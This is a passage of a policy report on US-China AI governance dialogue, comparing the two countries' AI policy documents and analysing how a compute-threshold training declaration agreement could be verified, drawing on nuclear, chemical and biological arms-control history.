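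McGuire has the most ambitious goal. He thinks Washington must first change the conditions that make Beijing unwilling to negotiate seriously, and he favors applying pressure through tighter controls. The simple model partly supports this, since a follower with little hope of overtaking the leader has little reason to cheat. But pressure also strengthens the belief that safety is an excuse for containment, and Beijing could respond by investing more in its own chips. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that using the safety talks to limit Chinese capabilities would undermine the talks.

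Chinese proposals mostly fall between technical exchange and red lines. In another of the Tsinghua essays, Sun Chenghao suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, and later extending it to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and suggests that experts instead divide the process into steps and identify which are too dangerous to automate. This could extend the 2024 statement to the systems that inform a nuclear decision.

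These proposals suit different kinds of limit, so the governments can pursue more than one. They can exchange test methods now with very little trust, which might bring their estimates of the risk closer together. A red line on a narrow use needs common definitions. A limit on pace needs reliable detection and probably also some benefit for the country that is behind.

### Where American and Chinese policies overlap

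The two countries' documents give some idea of which subjects would be easiest to discuss. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and corporate documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They collected the documents in April 2024, and most date from 2023 or later. They excluded international declarations to see what each country tells its own public and companies.

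Researchers fluent in both languages read every document line by line and extracted 430 passages, 241 from China and 189 from the United States. They labeled each passage by the risk or type of rule it discussed. Two of them then separately judged how closely the countries agreed on each subject and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently different readers applied the labels.

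| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and other groups |
| Moderate | Failure under unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
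| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and compute; liability; pilot projects |

The two countries agreed most on ordinary product safety, which has little effect on who wins the AI race. They agreed least on some of the measures that matter most for restraint, including compute controls and information disclosure. Even when they covered the same subject, they could treat it differently. For example, American documents addressed how much a model would help someone build a chemical weapon, while a Chinese test put hazardous chemicals in the same category of illegal content as gambling and pornography.

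Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from non-state groups, since both countries worry about the theft of model weights. They would leave reliability and other commercial questions to standards bodies. They caution that the subjects the countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

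The American half of the comparison is now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and the most prominent of those documents, Biden's 2023 order on AI, is no longer in force. China's newer safety frameworks put more emphasis on the loss of human control. A new comparison might show that Chinese policy has moved toward the American documents of 2023 while American policy has moved away from them.

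## How compliance could be checked and what companies would reveal

Neither Beijing nor Washington can rely on the other's promises about AI unless it can find out what the other country's companies are doing. Checking is difficult because private firms hold most of the evidence, alongside their most valuable secrets.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a test case in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. Developers, cloud providers and other operators of large data centers would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly controlled secretariat would check them. The agreement would set no caps, so either country could train a model of any size if it declared the run to the other in advance.

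Daley presents this as a way to study the problem, not as a draft treaty. It assumes that both countries prefer mutual warning to secrecy. If the leading country expected a small head start to become a permanent advantage, it would have no reason to join.

### How the secretariat would check a training run

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and Moonshot plans a run three times that size on chips rented from Alibaba. Daley gives only an outline, so some of these details are illustrative.

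Moonshot would first declare the run's planned size, location and start date. It would already have these details, but declaring them would reveal roughly when its next major model was due and how much it was spending. The secretariat could keep this from Moonshot's competitors, though probably not from the two governments.

The secretariat would also need an inventory of chips. Nvidia and Huawei would report the chips they had made and sold, Alibaba would report the chips it had in each building, and inspectors would count them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if countries let them in. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because only a few companies make advanced chips.

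A complete inventory would be awkward for some Chinese companies, since it would list any smuggled Nvidia chips. Beijing would probably want a promise that Washington would not punish the chips' owners.

During the run, Alibaba's systems would record which chips were working, when and for which customer. Cloud providers already collect much of this for billing. Alibaba could send the secretariat a daily hash of the record, which is a short code calculated from the data. Any change to the data produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the code. The secretariat would notice if Alibaba later changed the record, although Alibaba could still have entered something false in the first place.

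The secretariat would compare the records with the declaration and the inventory. If they did not match, it would ask for managed access, a visit during which the site may hide anything irrelevant to the inspection. Alibaba would have to open the building, Moonshot might have to repeat part of its training while inspectors watched, and Nvidia might have to explain where a missing batch of chips had gone.

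Governments are often reluctant to demand such visits. Uppsala University (2026) notes that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator, and proposes that unexplained computing activity trigger a visit automatically. That would suit an agreement between two great powers, because neither would have to accuse the other to get an inspection.

Daley suggests that the response to a violation could start with more inspections and go as far as suspending market access. Companies would bear much of that cost. A warning is worth little if it arrives after the developer has finished the model and copied it.

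A joint secretariat would be unusual. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 61 verification mechanisms in agreements between two parties and found that the parties inspected each other directly in 58 of them. But a secretariat might suit AI better, because companies would have more reason to share records with a body that worked for neither government alone.

### What a threshold of 10^26 operations would make visible

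California's SB 53 already applies at 10^26 operations, so large American developers have a reason to count them. According to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, or roughly 10^15. If training uses 40% of that speed, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run therefore needs:

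10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the developer needs about 29,000 chips. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts with their servers and cooling, which puts the whole run at about 47 megawatts. A developer with more time could use fewer chips:

| Length of run | H100s needed | Power, with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 29,000 | 47 megawatts |
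| 9 months | 10,700 | 17 megawatts |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 6 megawatts |

Few developers would choose the slower options. Epoch AI finds economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Parshall estimates that the limit would be about two years if an agreement slowed progress generally.

A 100-day run would be hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, mainly because of their cooling equipment. An outside observer could tell that a large site existed and was probably busy. The declaration and records would show whether it was training a model and how large the run was.

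Known sites pose the harder problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 29,000 H100s would be less than 2% of its capacity. If OpenAI could use every chip for one run, it would pass the threshold in about 40 hours, too quickly for monthly reports to give any warning.

Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, in which a company explains enough of its chip time to show that too little remains for a secret run. Over 100 days, Huawei's Horinger campus would have to account for about 64% of its estimated capacity, and a company with OpenAI's 2025 capacity would have to account for more than 98%. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that power readings alone set only a weak limit on hidden computing, but that re-running the declared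 work tightens that limit much further.

The agreement would also have to define what counts as an operation. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer using the smaller format could reach 10^26 operations in the same time with about half as many chips.

### What a compute threshold would miss

The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That is below the threshold, so GPT-5 would not have needed a declaration. DeepSeek reported about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for its V3 model, a thirtieth of the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26.

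More models will fall below a fixed threshold as training becomes more efficient. Parshall uses an estimate that better methods currently make training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 two years from now. The two governments could lower the threshold, but a run of 10^25 operations needs only 2,900 chips for 100 days. Those chips would draw about 5 megawatts, and a site that size is too small for satellites to detect reliably.

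A developer could also divide a run among several sites. If it does so openly and every site is in the inventory, the secretariat mostly needs to add up the records. This is harder when some sites, such as the foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent chips, are in countries that have not joined. A developer could in principle hide a run across many small sites, but Rahman estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would then need about $3.8 billion of hardware and lose much of its efficiency.

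Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is another gap because the threshold would not count the compute used to train the stronger model. The same is true when a developer downloads open weights and trains them further. A rule could add the original model's compute to the total, but this would work only if the developer disclosed where the answers or weights came from.

Developers increasingly improve models after the main stage of training. An agreement could count reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute, but it could not easily count the compute that a finished model uses to reason longer about a hard problem, or that thousands of copies use when working together on AI research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to run models for users and the other half for research and training. A threshold on training would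 not cover the first half.

*The Closing Window* (2026) reduces these problems to two conditions. Training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored data centers and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. GLM-5.3 and its successors will make the second condition harder to meet, because improving a published model's hacking skills takes far less compute than training the model did.

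The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects more broadly that arms control, which counts and caps weapons, does not suit AI because AI is a general-purpose capability. This is a strong objection to capping a country's "AI", but a weaker one to Daley's case for having countries report one kind of large industrial activity while letting them continue it.

### Finding data centers that nobody declared

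Records from declared sites provide no information about secret ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the search for undeclared compute as a separate task that depends more on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and sales records.

Researchers can already trace most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China with no owner identified. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for. A secret run of 10^26 operations would need about 3% of those chips.

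Hiding AI chips would be harder than obtaining them. A site with 10,000 H100s has rows of large cooling units that look out of place on a small building. The cooling for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's, and 100 chips fit inside a shipping container. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government worked hard to conceal it. Their 10-megawatt figure for satellites comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

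Electricity records could reveal smaller sites. Parshall calculates that even 16 H100s use about as much power as 20 American homes, and they run day and night, unlike most businesses. In the early 2010s, the Canadian utility BC Hydro compared the power flowing into its lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, looking for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Many of the growers' sites drew about as much power as 16 H100s would, and the utility eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

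BC Hydro, however, was examining its own network. Under an agreement, China and the United States would each have to show the secretariat detailed records of their power grids. Those records would also help an enemy choose which power lines to attack.

### Methods that reveal less

Companies would accept checks more readily if inspectors learned only whether a training run complied. Several methods aim to do this, but the ones that would best protect company secrets are mostly the least ready for use.

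With hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. Nvidia's recent chips combine this with encryption in a feature called confidential computing, which is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering the work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AISI and Anthropic. Each could inspect the code before it ran on private data from more than one organization, and only the results came out.

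Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial secrets but would not count on it against the United States or China, because its designers did not have such attackers in mind. Each government would also have to trust chips from the other's companies. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any.

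Another method does not rely on the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every data cable between a data center and the outside world. It would hash everything that passed through and send inspectors only the hashes, while the company kept the data itself.

Inspectors could later pick some of the hashes at random. The company would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would check it against the hashes and repeat the work. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret run out over the cables, but it would not prevent the run itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on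 a disk.

A zero-knowledge proof would reveal even less. It would let a developer prove mathematically that it had followed a declared training procedure without disclosing the data or the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for models with up to 13 billion parameters, based on timings of the separate operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about 77 times as many parameters as the largest of these. Even a perfect proof could not show that the developer had done nothing beyond the declared run.

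In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most were the least developed. One of these is a meter inside each chip that counts its operations, but it would not cover the millions of chips already in use.

| Method | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and chip counts | How many chips a site has and how it is laid out | Usable now, with access |
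| Cloud providers' records | Who used how many chips, and when | Usable now if the provider is honest |
| Confidential computing | The result of an agreed test | On sale, but doubtful against a great power |
| Network devices and re-running work | Hashes, then whether the work matches | Designs and small pilots |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations each chip performed | Up to 4 years of development, then about 4 more to become widespread |
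| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether the declared run followed the rules | Cost estimates for small models |

Work on pilots has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a test system that re-runs work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish what fails. A rack holds a few dozen chips at most, so these projects are still far smaller than a data center with 100,000 chips.

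*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that countries could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues similarly expect that a determined government could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. They consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews closer to ready. Those would probably work less well in China, where an engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners could face prosecution for espionage.

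### Why limits on military use are harder to check

Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about AI weapons. They expect that even five years of effort would allow only limited verification of rules on these weapons.

Training a large model takes weeks, thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but using one takes far less. An army can copy a finished model onto a few servers or, if it is small enough, into a drone. Inspectors could confirm that the drone waits for an officer's approval before firing, but a technician could change that setting after they left.

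Secrecy is also a greater obstacle. Even Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude on classified networks, and Chinese inspectors would be no more likely to see it. The information inspectors would need would also be useful to an enemy, since someone who knows how a drone recognizes a tank can work out how to disguise one.

The understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen would be especially hard to check. To show that a human was involved in a major operation, a government would have to hand over records of real attacks. Those records could prove that an officer pressed a button, but not that the officer considered the decision.

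Governments could still exchange written rules on who must approve an autonomous weapon and what tests it must pass. That would make their policies easier to compare, but it would not prove that anyone followed the rules.

### Why access that reassures also exposes secrets

The same conflict between openness and security has obstructed arms control for a century. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals rarely agree to stop an arms race because inspectors would learn more than whether their hosts are cheating. Fear of cheating is the usual explanation, but a country could remove that fear by allowing inspections.

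In their model, one state might arm secretly and the other might monitor it. A deal has to meet two conditions. The monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, and it must not give the monitoring state too large a military advantage. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the first condition is roughly:

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, *d* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and *G* is the gain from success. The effort costs *k*, and *S* is the benefit the deal creates, which the cheater loses if the deal collapses.

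If *p* is 10%, *G* is 100, *k* is 2 and *S* is 20, the deal needs a detection rate of at least a third. It fails if spies and satellites would catch only 20% of attempts, and inspections that raised the rate to 50% would save it. But if the inspectors also learned military secrets worth 25 to their own government, that government would do better to break the deal and use them. If every level of access that deters cheating also reveals too much, no level will work.

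Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in cases that account for almost 40% of the world's spending on arms over two centuries. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War partly because it thought the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which rivals could count through ordinary spying. Most Cold War agreements also covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

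Large data centers are easy to see from outside, but the computing inside them is not. Inspectors checking the size of a training run might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. Daley points out that this information would also reveal how quickly a country could mobilize its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

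Companies also have reason to worry about what inspectors could learn. The order in which a developer trains on different data, and the experiments that failed, can be worth as much to a competitor as the finished model. American developers that accuse Chinese companies of distillation are unlikely to want Chinese inspectors to have access to their model weights. Huawei might not want Americans to know how often its chips break down.

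### Daley's three warnings and the dispute of 1963

Daley draws three warnings for AI from the history of arms control. The first is Coe and Vaynman's point that evidence of compliance comes mixed with secrets. The second is that better monitoring technology can also improve spying. Software that spots an undeclared run in a laboratory's records could also work out the laboratory's schedule, especially when the records are combined with satellite images and job advertisements. The third is that a company would have to consider what future AI systems might find in records it hands over today.

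The third warning is that politicians, not engineers, decide how much verification is enough. Daley's main example comes from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

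Neither number, seven inspections a year or three, came from a scientific calculation. Suppose 50 tremors a year still looked suspicious after instruments had recorded them, and one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 14% chance of finding it with seven visits and a 6% chance with three. A better seismograph would have left fewer suspicious tremors and raised both chances, but each government would still have had to decide what risk of being deceived was acceptable.

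The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work and about the wording of the treaty. They never resolved their differences, and the treaty they signed that August banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It did not cover underground tests, which both countries continued for decades.

A compute agreement would raise similar questions about what size of secret run must be detectable, how quickly and with what probability. It could also require far more inspections. Parshall estimates that under a much stricter agreement, covering sites with as few as 16 chips, finding hidden sites in the United States could in many scenarios take about 30,000 inspections a year, roughly as many as the federal workplace safety agency carries out.

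Daley expects the three problems to make one another worse. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. In the other country, opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. As a result, a better monitoring tool could make an agreement less likely.

To slow this cycle, Daley wants checks to have what he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected company can confirm for itself what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting them to ignore the rest. The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed works this way, because the company can watch every hash that leaves the building. Daley considers filterability unproven for an entire agreement against a hostile government.

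### What happened with chemical and biological weapons

Two earlier negotiations show how much private industry can affect the result. Chemical companies helped make an inspection agreement on chemical weapons possible, while the drug industry's objections contributed to the failure of one on biological weapons.

Diplomats finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, after more than a decade of talks. Some ingredients of the weapons it bans are also used to make products such as plastics and pesticides, so inspectors had to enter ordinary factories. Manufacturers in the United States, Europe, Japan and Australia advised the negotiators, and some opened their plants for trial inspections before the text was final. They wanted rules that protected their secrets and kept their industry from being linked with poison gas.

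The convention reflects that advice. Companies declare listed chemicals only above set quantities, which exempts many small users. During a challenge inspection, a plant can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can also ask inspectors to test only whether samples contain listed chemicals, so they do not learn the recipe for a legal product. American manufacturers later lobbied the Senate to approve the convention, partly because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

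The Chemical Weapons Convention has not worked perfectly. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, and no member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The American drug industry had opposed routine visits. Daley notes that disputes over defensive research and export controls also contributed to the failure.

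The technology made agreement harder. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how civilian uses affect arms control in *Dual Use Deception*. Daley concludes from their work that cooperation is hardest when military and civilian activities look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy. For example, the same fermentation tank can make beer, a vaccine or a biological weapon.

| Condition | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | AI training above 10^26 operations |
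|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the sites | Mostly large plants | From large plants to small laboratories | Large data centers |
| Evidence of a violation | Traces of a listed chemical | Often an organism that also has legal uses | Chip time that nobody can explain |
| The main secrets | Production methods, which a plant can partly cover | Strains and methods, which a sample may reveal | Weights and training methods, which are easy to copy |
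| Position of American industry | Mostly supportive | Mostly opposed to routine visits | Divided |

AI shares several conditions that helped the chemical negotiators. Large training runs need big, identifiable sites, a few companies supply the chips, and a quantity threshold would exempt nearly every ordinary business. Some industry leaders are asking for rules, as Amodei and Altman did in November. Market access could again be an incentive, for example if a government let only companies that accepted inspections buy the best chips.

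In other respects AI is closer to biology. The same chips do permitted and undeclared work, often for both civilian and military customers, and a thief could copy the most valuable secrets in minutes. AI companies would also give up more than chemical companies did. Few chemical manufacturers wanted to sell nerve gas, so they lost little from the ban, but a training run above the threshold produces an AI developer's main product.

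The comparison with chemicals holds only if the threshold stays high. A training run of 10^26 operations needs a facility comparable to a chemical plant. If better methods forced the two governments to lower the threshold to 10^24, about 290 chips could finish a run in 100 days, and inspectors would have to find small sites that look like any other, as in biology.

The chemical companies' trial inspections are the easiest part of this history to copy. Daley recommends joint technical tests before governments settle their negotiating positions. Seismologists ran such tests for two decades before the full nuclear test ban of 1996. One American and one Chinese cloud provider could each let a mixed team try to verify a small, harmless training run, with no military work nearby. The team could then report how much of the run it confirmed and what else it learned about the company.
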